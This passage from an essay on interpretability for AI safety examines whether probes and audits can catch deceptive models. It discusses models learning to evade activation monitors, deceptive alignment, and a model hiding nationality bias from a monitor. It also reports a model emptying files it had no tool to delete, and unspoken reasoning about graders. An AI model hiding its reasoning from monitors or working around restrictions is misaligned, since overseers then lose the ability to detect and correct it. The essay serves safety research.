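If one tool flags 50 transcripts, the other flags 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. Together the tools have found 70, so about 30 remain. But the formula assumes that a transcript missed by one tool is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Obfuscation would probably violate this assumption, because whatever hides a thought from one tool may also hide it from the other. The estimate would then be too low, and the error would be largest when models were best at hiding their thoughts.

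Tools also can't reveal behaviour that nobody has prompted. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, including with the model's test awareness suppressed. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to a lack of long working sessions in the tests, so the early version could have passed without hiding anything.

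### Can models adjust their own activations?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied whether Claude models can deliberately control their activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked the models to write out a given sentence, such as one about an old photograph, while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how strongly the direction for that word was present in the activations.

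The direction was more active when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The models could therefore change an internal state on request without the change appearing in what they wrote. In some newer models, the direction's activity also faded before the last layer, so the word was represented in the middle of the network but had little direct influence on the output.

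Deliberate obfuscation requires, among other abilities, control over internal representations, which the models showed only crudely. Making a concept more active is also different from hiding it. When Lindsey told the models not to think about aquariums, their representation of aquariums was still more active than their representations of words the prompt hadn't mentioned. A model that tried to suppress a deceptive plan in the same way might make the plan easier to detect.

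The models' instructions also named the concept. A model trying to evade a monitor would have to work out for itself which signature to change, then keep using the concept without that signature. Lindsey's experiments didn't test either ability. He described the models' introspective abilities in general as unreliable and dependent on context. However, the most capable model he tested was Claude Opus 4.1, which is much weaker than Mythos 5.2, so these results provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

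Monitoring can fail even if models do none of this deliberately. Barez and colleagues report that training can produce models that defeat activation monitors.

### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

Using interpretability tools in training is risky, but there is also a case for it. In their 2018 paper, Olah and his co-authors argued that feedback on outputs may not be enough if a problem rarely appears in training. Feedback on the model's internal process might teach it to make the right decisions for the right reasons. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares this to asking students to show their work, and Hubinger adds that it could steer training away from models that nobody can interpret. He also argues that an AI-assisted overseer could more easily supervise a model that training has made more transparent.

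The argument against training a model to score low on a deception probe is that developers could lose their independent check. After such training, a low reading may mean that the model has become honest or that its deception no longer triggers the probe. Developers could use a second tool, kept out of training, to tell the difference, but only if the two tools responded to different signatures of deception. Otherwise, training that made the first tool unreliable might do the same to the second.

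The argument for training on a model's internals is strongest for faults that also show up in its outputs, because developers can then check whether the training worked. If they use a probe to discourage invented facts, they can compare the model's answers with reliable sources to see whether accuracy has improved. They have no equivalent check for a plan that the model would carry out only after deployment, so the argument is weakest for hidden deception, the problem that makes interpretability so attractive to safety researchers.

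Developers can also act on a reading without rewarding or penalising it. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. It emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. Penalising the guilt feature might only teach the model to represent guilt differently. Supplying the missing tool would remove the cause and give the model no incentive to change its internals.

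Developers have published few policies on using interpretability tools in training. Anthropic says that with Mythos Preview it sometimes fixed problems in training that its monitoring of features had revealed, but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". This describes one model and isn't a promise about later ones. Fixing those problems also used the features as an indirect signal. If developers keep fixing what their tools reveal, the remaining problems will increasingly be ones that the tools can't detect. This pressure is far weaker than a penalty on every training example, but it builds up over many rounds of training.

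A policy may also fail by accident. The same system card mentions an incident that could have inadvertently influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning. A similar mistake with activations would be harder to notice, because training would have taught the model to satisfy the same tool that developers would normally use to check for damage.

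## Which premise would fail first as capabilities grow?

Training can break the non-obfuscation premise in a model of any ability, so the four premises can't be neatly ordered by the capability level at which they fail. Tractability depends on how many features a model stores and uses at once, and the single-pass premise depends on how far the model's reasoning is spread across tokens and tools. Comprehensibility depends on how much the model's concepts differ from human ones. Non-obfuscation depends on what training rewards and, in more capable models, on whether the model has goals that hiding something would serve.

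These usually grow together, but they don't have to. Suppose a developer trains a small model of chemistry only on its own experiments, much as AlphaZero learned chess. People might stop understanding its concepts while it was still small enough to untangle. Another developer might add a deception probe to the reward of a weak chatbot and ruin the probe in the first training run. The order in which the premises fail therefore depends partly on how developers build their models.

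### Too many features to untangle

Tractability is the most obvious candidate to fail first, because some teams have already given up on its strong form. Google DeepMind says near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach". *The Story So Far*, a 2026 commentary on the field, describes researchers abandoning the hope of "One True Technique" and starting over.

But growing capability didn't cause the strong form to fail, because nobody had ever fully untangled a large language model at any level of capability. Growth has widened the gap, since larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. It is also unclear how small that error would have to be for the premise to hold, so nobody can identify the model at which it failed. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that it couldn't conclude from a lower error what the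 autoencoders were good for.

The tractability premise would be less likely to fail first if the unexplained share shrank towards zero over a series of stronger models while the cost of interpreting them stayed a fixed fraction of the cost of training them. Cheap methods for building models that are sparse from the start would have the same effect, but neither development looks close.

The weak form is much better supported, and it does not seem to depend on the strong one. Google DeepMind had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also failed to beat the simple steering vector that suppressed test awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

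### Thinking that happens outside the network

The single-pass premise came under strain more suddenly, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but the argument that it would fail is older. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023) summarises a talk in which Connor Leahy argued that an AGI will keep learning as it runs and will move large parts of its thinking into its environment. Predicting such a system requires a model of the environment as well as the network. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, borrows Leahy's example of a system that looks in a recipe book and follows the instructions. A researcher could explain every weight in that system and still not know what it would cook.

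One reader objected that storing thoughts outside the network would be too slow, so an AGI would improve its own network instead. Leahy strongly disagreed, but said that the question was a crux and that he might be wrong. Developments so far support his view, since agents now call tools and work from their own notes. But people can often read notes and tool calls more easily than activations, so the failure of the single-pass premise matters less than it seems to, as long as that record stays legible.

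Astra suggests the opposite trend, since it does more work in each pass and writes less. If that trend continued, the single-pass premise would become somewhat more plausible again, but each pass might contain more features and stranger ones, which would make the other premises less plausible.

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) suggests more broadly that an AGI and its environment will be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what the system will do faster than by running it. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a forest. The essay compares detailed work on circuits to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, which almost a thousand neuroscientists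 boycotted.

This argument challenges both strong tractability and the single-pass premise, because it implies that a detailed explanation would take at least as much work as trial and error. A reader replied that safety may not need detailed predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. The essay itself allows for coarse predictions of limited scope. Whether a model would disable its monitor given the chance is a fairly coarse question, so the weak forms largely withstand this objection.

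### Training that rewards a clean reading

For a developer who only wants a working probe, non-obfuscation is the premise most likely to fail first. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which language models learned to evade monitors of their activations when researchers trained them to. Google DeepMind expects that any method that uses a model's internals to influence training will break under enough training pressure.

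The amount of pressure needed to make a model obfuscate varies, though. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2026 that putting a deception probe into the reward can teach a model to obfuscate, but that developers can prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point or by giving the probe's penalty enough weight.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a gentler use of a probe on models of increasing size. While collecting training preferences, they used the probe only to choose which of two simulated judges would assess each answer, not as part of the reward. The cheap judge could be fooled by plausible lies and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. When the probe flagged an answer, a careful judge took over and preferred the lie only about 12% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on the judges'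 choices and used it to train the language model.

With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, but 14% of answers from one with 405 billion. If larger models were better at exploiting the probe's blind spots, this share should have risen.

Still, 14% is a lot, because a probe that really caught 99% of a model's lies would leave undetected lies in at most 1% of its answers. Either training favoured the kind of lies that the probe misses, or the model that graded the answers mistook some honest ones for lies. The researchers also kept each model close to its starting point, which is one of the precautions against obfuscation. The result is mildly good news about training pressure, but it is almost no evidence about intent, since nothing suggests that these models had any wish to deceive.

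Non-obfuscation would move later in the order of failure if developers kept their interpretability tools out of training and the activations of much stronger models still revealed what those models were hiding. A single clear case of a model misleading a tool it had not been trained against would move the premise earlier.

### Concepts without names

Olah expected models' concepts to become alien only above human level, so on his account the comprehensibility premise should fail last. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) suggests that current language models may already use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

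Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could be put in a numbered list. An idealised activation space is continuous, and no numbered list can cover all the ways of dividing it. Almost all possible distinctions therefore have no description. This is correct, but it proves little about real models, which store numbers with finite precision and do not need most of those distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

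Their more troubling point is that researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it inside the model. This is an efficient way to find what models and people have in common, but it doesn't reveal what they don't share. Researchers could therefore have a long run of successes even if parts of the model nobody has examined are already incomprehensible to people.

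But a missing word doesn't imply an unlearnable concept. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue where English has one, and an English speaker can quickly learn the difference. Some xeno-representations might be merely unfamiliar, like the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. A truly alien concept wouldn't always defeat a monitor either. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers could locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. A monitor could watch for an unnamed feature that always became active just before sabotage, though researchers would first have to catch some sabotage to discover the link.

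The weak form requires people to label examples of the property they want to detect, which is already a problem for strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector fairly. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

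In one example, a model learned to summarise loan applications, which a second copy then accepted or rejected. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have planned this to get past the monitor, or picked up the habit without knowing why. In other tests, researchers ask a model to play a deceptive character, and it is unclear whether a model that plays along is deceiving anyone.

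People understand deception, but they lack a way to establish what a model believes and wants. Greater capability could help if stronger models deceive in ways that can only be explained as strategy, though it could also make them better at leaving no clear examples. So even for a concept as familiar as lying, comprehensibility might not be the last premise to fail.

### The order depends on the goal

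Which premise fails first depends on what the interpretability work is for. For someone who wants to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, the tractability premise will fail first. Someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a database after six hours of work will have trouble with the single-pass premise long before a complete dictionary matters. A company that runs one deception probe on every conversation should worry most about its own training process. A safety board judging a model's design for a new protein may find that its experts can't understand the concepts involved, even though the deception probe still works.

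| Premise | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Untested: nobody has measured how long specialists need to understand features in a series of ever stronger models | Strained: people know what deception is but can't confidently label the strategic kind |
| Tractability | Failed: even very large dictionaries leave much of the activations unexplained | Holding: probes and steering vectors for single concepts work on leading models |
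| Single-pass | Strained: no method yet explains a long chain of reasoning, though studying a few well-chosen passes might | Holding: signs of concealment have appeared at individual tokens, though a cause can outlast its trace |
| Non-obfuscation | Untested: a tool can't show what it has missed | Strained: signatures survive ordinary training, but training against a probe can remove them |

Among the strong forms, the tractability premise failed first, and the single-pass premise is next. Among the weak forms, non-obfuscation looks the most likely to fail outright, because a single decision about training can suddenly break it. The others would probably fail more gradually, one field or one kind of task at a time. This ordering assumes that competition will tempt developers to train on whatever signals they have. If they all refrained, labelling would probably become the first serious problem.

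### How one failure hides another

Researchers usually have to infer which premise has failed from a symptom that could have several causes. If a sparse autoencoder leaves 20% of a model's activations unexplained, tractability may have failed, or the missing part might contain concepts that nobody has words for. In the second case, a larger dictionary would produce entries that nobody could label. But an entry that nobody can label might be either an alien concept or a jumble of ordinary ones. Splitting it further could help to tell which, since a jumble should separate into concepts that people recognise.

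A low reading on a deception probe is worse than a visible symptom, because a model that successfully obfuscates its deception gives the same reading as one that isn't deceptive.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that superposition and the errors of current tools rule out very confident conclusions even if models can't obfuscate. A reader suggested in the comments that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% where deception might be hiding. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered.

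Nanda doubted that even understanding 99.9% of a model would be safe, at least as researchers now use the word "understand". A feature may not mean quite what its label says, and the exact strengths of the features could carry information that nobody has noticed. Deception might therefore be hidden in the part of the model that everyone considers explained.

### What a clean audit is worth

A simple calculation shows how much obfuscation would matter. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that an interpretability tool flags 90% of misaligned models and 1% of aligned ones. If *p* is the share of models that are misaligned, *m* the share of those that pass the audit, and *f* the false alarm rate, then the chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned is

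*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and 10 of those pass. Of the 900 aligned models, 891 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 901 chance, or about 1.1%, of being misaligned. The table compares this with cases in which some misaligned models fool the tool completely and trigger alarms only at the false alarm rate.

| Misaligned models that mislead the tool | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Risk after a clean result |
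|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 891 | 1.1% |
| Half | about 55 | 891 | 5.8% |
| All | 99 | 891 | 10% |

In the last case, the developer has learned nothing from the audit. But even if only 12% of misaligned models misled the tool, the risk after a clean result would double, to about 2.3%.

A second tool helps much less if some misaligned models can mislead both. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are otherwise independent. If no model misleads either tool, a second clean result reduces the risk of misalignment from 1.1% to about 0.1%. But if half of misaligned models mislead both, it reduces the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%.

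Nobody knows which row of the table applies. If Smith and colleagues are right, developers can't measure the 90%, because without confidently labelled examples they can't count how many cases a detector catches. The figure would also have to hold for new models. A commenter on Nanda's post mentioned a probe for strategic deception that was 95% to 99% accurate, but Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes allowed more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data and new generations of models.

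Unfamiliar data at least tends to cause visible failures. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on one set of lies and used it on another, false alarms rose to impractical levels. If the tool in the example flagged half of all aligned models, the chance that an alarm was genuine would fall from 91% to 17%. A developer would soon notice so many false alarms. Obfuscation makes alarms rarer, which is easy to mistake for progress.

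### An audit with nothing to find

Segerie attacks all four premises. He doubts that anyone can define features clearly or untangle them, warns that concepts may be alien, repeats Leahy's point about thinking that happens outside the network, and notes that interpretability relies on a model not working against the people who read it. His main target is enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. This plan could fail even if every premise held. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that is trying to use one or to a model that recognises them in luggage. Danger usually comes from how features combine, just as a molecule's danger comes from how its atoms are arranged.

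The objection is strong against lists of features but weaker against circuits, which do describe combinations of features. Part of the essay is also out of date. Segerie wrote in 2023 that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had learned anything about deception from interpretability. Researchers have since used it to find test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and unspoken reasoning about graders in Mythos Preview. He preferred to monitor the chain of thought, and put the chance that models would reason in fairly readable English at about 60%. Such monitoring has become less dependable as models write less in their chains of thought.

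His most difficult argument is one he quotes from Hubinger. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only because that serves other goals, but it can do this without any plan to deceive. It might just have learned that pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain influence. Hubinger compares it to a factory-cleaning robot with no plan for what to do in a jungle. It would start to work out a plan if it found itself in a jungle, but nobody could have found that plan by inspecting the robot in the factory.

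Such a model would pass the audit without misleading anyone, because its activations would accurately show that it wasn't planning to seize power. In the calculation, it would count among the misaligned models that trigger alarms only at the false alarm rate. Auditors could try to stage the situation in which a plan would form, but a capable model might recognise the test. Otherwise they would have to monitor the model in real use and catch the plan as it formed, using a probe built before any such plan existed.

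## Has any agenda named the signs that would show a premise has failed?

A developer who monitors a model with a probe needs to know when to stop trusting the probe. It helps to settle this in advance, because people who have spent years on a method can usually find an excuse for one bad result. A useful warning sign passes four tests:

- someone wrote it down before the results came in;
- people can measure it;
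- it has a threshold, so two people with the same data would agree on whether the premise had failed;
- crossing the threshold has a stated consequence.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy reports that a 2024 review found one round had finished three days late. The delay could be identified because the policy set an exact interval, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, so even an exact threshold doesn't bind a developer that is free to change it.

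### Anthropic's interpretability goal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs levels of AI capability with safeguards. For AI that could take over the work of large research teams, Anthropic plans systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Anthropic puts more detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress.

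From February 2026 the roadmap included the goal of using interpretability, by 1 October, in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). This is a good standard for any interpretability tool, since one that only confirms what ordinary testing has shown adds little safety. But Anthropic didn't define "meaningful", so one suspicious feature in one transcript might have been enough, or the tools might have had to change a release decision.

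Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. Anthropic didn't say in the update whether interpretability had found anything that behavioural tests had missed. It probably had, since the activation verbalizer picked up reasoning about graders that Mythos Preview never wrote down. The goal had no threshold, so nobody can say whether Anthropic met it. Anthropic had also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by assessing deliberately misaligned models, but said it did less of this than intended.

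The current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists no public goal for interpretability. Employees and the board see an unredacted version, which may include one. Anthropic is reconsidering which goals are most effective for alignment and plans to publish more about this. The policy requires it to disclose missed or changed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports must discuss how effective the company's safeguards are, but the list of required contents doesn't include an error rate for interpretability tools.

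Another goal on the same roadmap did have a threshold. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It later compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The internal method beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other.

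Anthropic could have set a similar target for interpretability. Its auditing agent had found a hidden motive at least nine percentage points more often with a natural language autoencoder than without one. That gap measures extra signal, and a comparison with purely behavioural auditing would have fitted the goal exactly. Anthropic would only have needed to choose the smallest gap that counted as success.

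Anthropic did apply this standard to a different safeguard, an extra check of its training data against its published principles for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. But a check that finds nothing new could be either redundant or unable to detect the problem, and planting some faulty data would help to tell which.

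### A threshold for capability

Anthropic has set much more exact thresholds for what its models can do. Under its policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts as automated if AI progress is twice as fast as both the pace expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended pace seen without them, and automation is a plausible cause.

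At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers meet very high standards of evidence and consider "the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. This comes close to a warning sign for the non-obfuscation premise, since it sets a written threshold beyond which developers should trust the evidence less.

But the threshold measures how capable the models are, not whether anyone can still read their activations, and even a weak model can learn to evade a probe. The advice is also one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

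Even capability thresholds become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it didn't have to rely on that judgement alone. A developer could likewise add safeguards once it was no longer sure that its interpretability tools worked, without waiting for proof that they had failed.

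Anthropic avoids more detail because it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This is a fair reason, since a developer that commits to a number too early may spend years improving the wrong thing, which is roughly what happened with sparse autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's failed prediction

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with a given number of active features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody could directly check the features an autoencoder learned against them.

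The team later called this approach a significant tactical error. It had hoped that autoencoders would provide an interpretable picture of any activation, but felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could. Zero reconstruction error was unrealistic, and the team didn't know how low the error had to be.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried using autoencoders to detect when a user wanted something harmful, a task that people could score without reference to interpretability. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals. They predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, because if the features matched the model's real concepts, the probe would have less opportunity to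 learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 4,046 prompts. Some prompts used jailbreaks to make harmful requests. Others contained alarming text but asked for something harmless, such as a count of its words. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless uses that were absent from the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

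The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe was nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

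The researchers suspected that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had never been trained on the model's own chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment suggests why the old measure had been so uninformative. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's performance by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered until the inputs changed, when a safety monitor needs to keep working.

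The DeepMind team found the result disheartening but not enough to justify changing course, and gave more weight to the pattern across several studies. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote that paper, so it wasn't fully independent. Other researchers had reported negative results on steering and on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Some results were more encouraging, including one on unlearning in image generators.

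Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. The team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders, though it kept them as a tool, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. It said it might return to this research if someone made significant progress on autoencoders' main problems.

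### Was the prediction a warning sign?

The team had a clear expectation before it saw the results, and a good way to measure them. Its rough standard for success was that autoencoders should beat the baseline, or come close while doing something different. But it published its account of the prediction together with the results, and it hadn't said beforehand what it would do if the prediction failed. It decided afterwards, based on several studies, to deprioritise autoencoders.

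The judgement was reasonable, but someone more attached to autoencoders could have seen the same evidence and kept working on them. The team found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much any one result should count, because a single success might come from a lucky choice of task and a single failure from an unsuitable one. In hindsight, the researchers weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the other methods.

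They also couldn't tell which premise had failed, which a warning sign should ideally show. The autoencoder might have missed the right concepts, which would be a failure of tractability. Or "harmful intent" might not correspond to a few simple concepts in the model, perhaps because it depends on the values of whoever labels the examples. In that case, a better autoencoder wouldn't help.

The table applies the four tests to this prediction, to Anthropic's goals, and to statements from other agendas.

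| Statement | In writing beforehand | Measurable | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 | Yes | No, because nobody has a full list of problems | "Most" | None stated |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism | Yes | No | A "convincing case" against it | Researchers should consider other work |
| ARC's "huge red flag" if it keeps failing to understand learned structure | Yes | Partly | No deadline | None stated |
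| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Yes | It could have been | "Meaningful" | Public progress report |
| Anthropic's jailbreak goal, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Match or beat the bounty programme | Public progress report |
| Smith and colleagues' prediction about probes | Not published beforehand | Yes | Roughly | None fixed in advance |

None of the statements about interpretability passes all four tests. Google DeepMind's team has a stricter rule for individual projects. It aims to find out within about two weeks whether a research direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign that it is. The team could apply a similar rule to its belief that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, but it would need a longer deadline and agreement on what counts as a resemblance.

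### A good score without understanding

Judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks can favor tools that don't explain their answers. The best probe in the DeepMind experiment, for example, was an ordinary linear classifier. If developers always switch to the highest-scoring tool, their scores could keep rising while they understand less and less about why. They would then have no way to predict when the tool would stop working.

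An early version of the experiment had a flaw that would have made the linear probe's higher score misleading. All the harmless examples that were questions came from one dataset, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for a question mark. The researchers noticed this only because the autoencoder, which scored lower than the probe, had a feature that seemed to represent question marks and was among its best for separating the two groups. They fixed the data, which helped the linear probe too.

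Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws using simpler methods, so autoencoders aren't indispensable, but this does show that a single score isn't enough. Google DeepMind's team makes a similar point about lie detectors. A detector that only recognised open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a task could differ from the real goal.

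Barez and colleagues try to avoid the problem by evaluating interpretability methods along five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the parts of a model that a method calls important really affect the behaviour;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour those parts account for;
- stability: whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt;
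- causal validity: whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it;
- human interpretability: whether people can understand the explanation and use it.

They ask researchers to report all five, including the unfavourable results. Under this scheme, a near-perfect score would not be enough for the linear probe. Researchers would also have to show that its direction affected the model's behaviour and that people could say what the probe had detected.

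The framework evaluates methods on a given model, so it has no criterion for when a premise has failed. Barez and colleagues admit that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration. But researchers could turn several of its measurements into warning signs by repeating them on a series of stronger models.

### A possible sign for each premise

The measurements in the table below are taken or adapted from published work. Tracking them across stronger models extends that work, and the thresholds and consequences are invented to show what a complete warning sign would look like.

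| Premise | Measurement | Origin | Invented threshold and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Share of the variation in activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained | Completeness metric from Barez and colleagues | If it rises for two generations at a fixed share of training compute, the developer stops using dictionaries as evidence that something is absent |
| Comprehensibility | How much explanations help people predict a model's behaviour | Human-interpretability metric from Barez and colleagues | If the benefit halves, specialists get more time before a release |
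| Single-pass | Share of important decisions that researchers can change by intervening in one pass | Adapted from the coverage metric of Barez and colleagues | If it falls below half, audits must also explain the written reasoning and the use of tools |
| Non-obfuscation | Share of planted secrets that auditors find | Auditing games | If it falls by ten percentage points, a clean audit no longer counts in favour of a release |

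Reconstruction error, the sign for tractability, is the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says it may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. A falling error therefore can't show that the premise holds. A rising error would still count against it, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where the missing information mattered most in the DeepMind experiment.

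For comprehensibility, Barez and colleagues suggest showing people an explanation and asking them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. The benefit of the explanation is

P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

Testing whether an explanation improves people's predictions is better than asking whether it makes sense, because a persuasive but wrong explanation should lead to bad predictions. However, the improvement can shrink on newer models simply because people have fewer mistakes left to correct. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy from 60% to 80% on an older model, and from 90% to 94% on a newer one. The improvement has fallen from 20 points to 4, but the explanations removed half of the mistakes on the older model and 40% on the newer one, so they have become only slightly less useful.

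The choice of participants also matters. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the model's field, or the reverse. For a model that does advanced chemistry, the participants should probably include chemists and have enough time to learn any unfamiliar concepts.

The single-pass sign needs the most adaptation. Barez and colleagues measure the share of inputs on which changing the chosen components has a meaningful effect:

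E[**1**(|*s*(*S*, *x*)| ≥ τ)]

Here *s*(*S*, *x*) is how much the behaviour changes on input *x* when researchers replace the activations of components *S*, τ is the smallest effect that counts, and **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a model that reasons at length, researchers could use resampling to find the sentence that mattered most to each final decision, then intervene only in the forward pass that began that sentence and see whether the decision changed. If it changed in 120 of 200 tasks, the share would be 60%.

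That number would depend heavily on τ, so researchers would have to choose τ before the experiment. They would also need to compare the result with the effect of replacing random components, since any large enough disturbance can disrupt a long chain of reasoning. The measurement would show that the researchers had found a place to intervene, but it wouldn't explain the decision.

### Auditing games and planted secrets

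Non-obfuscation is the hardest premise to test because researchers can't count deceptions they fail to detect. Auditing games, such as the exercise Amodei described, avoid this problem because researchers plant the secret themselves, so they know when an audit misses it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, in which four teams looked for a model's hidden goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result alone can't show how much interpretability helped. Google DeepMind's team admires the study but notes that the training data included a small number of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

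Anthropic's later experiment with an AI auditor supports the same conclusion, since the natural language autoencoder helped only when the auditor couldn't search the pretraining documents. A developer testing interpretability should therefore withhold those documents, or at least report results with and without them.

Planted secrets are probably easier to find than natural ones for other reasons as well. The designers have to think of the secret, so it is always something people can understand. They usually add it through a short period of special training, which may leave a more concentrated trace than a goal that formed gradually. The auditors also know there is something to find, so they keep looking, whereas a team auditing an ordinary model might reasonably stop after a week. A high detection rate on planted secrets may therefore overstate how often auditors would find natural ones,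 but a low rate is a serious warning that they would miss natural ones too.

Auditing games also need many more models than researchers have used so far. Suppose auditors find every secret in *n* independently designed models. The lowest true detection rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

*p*ⁿ = 0.05

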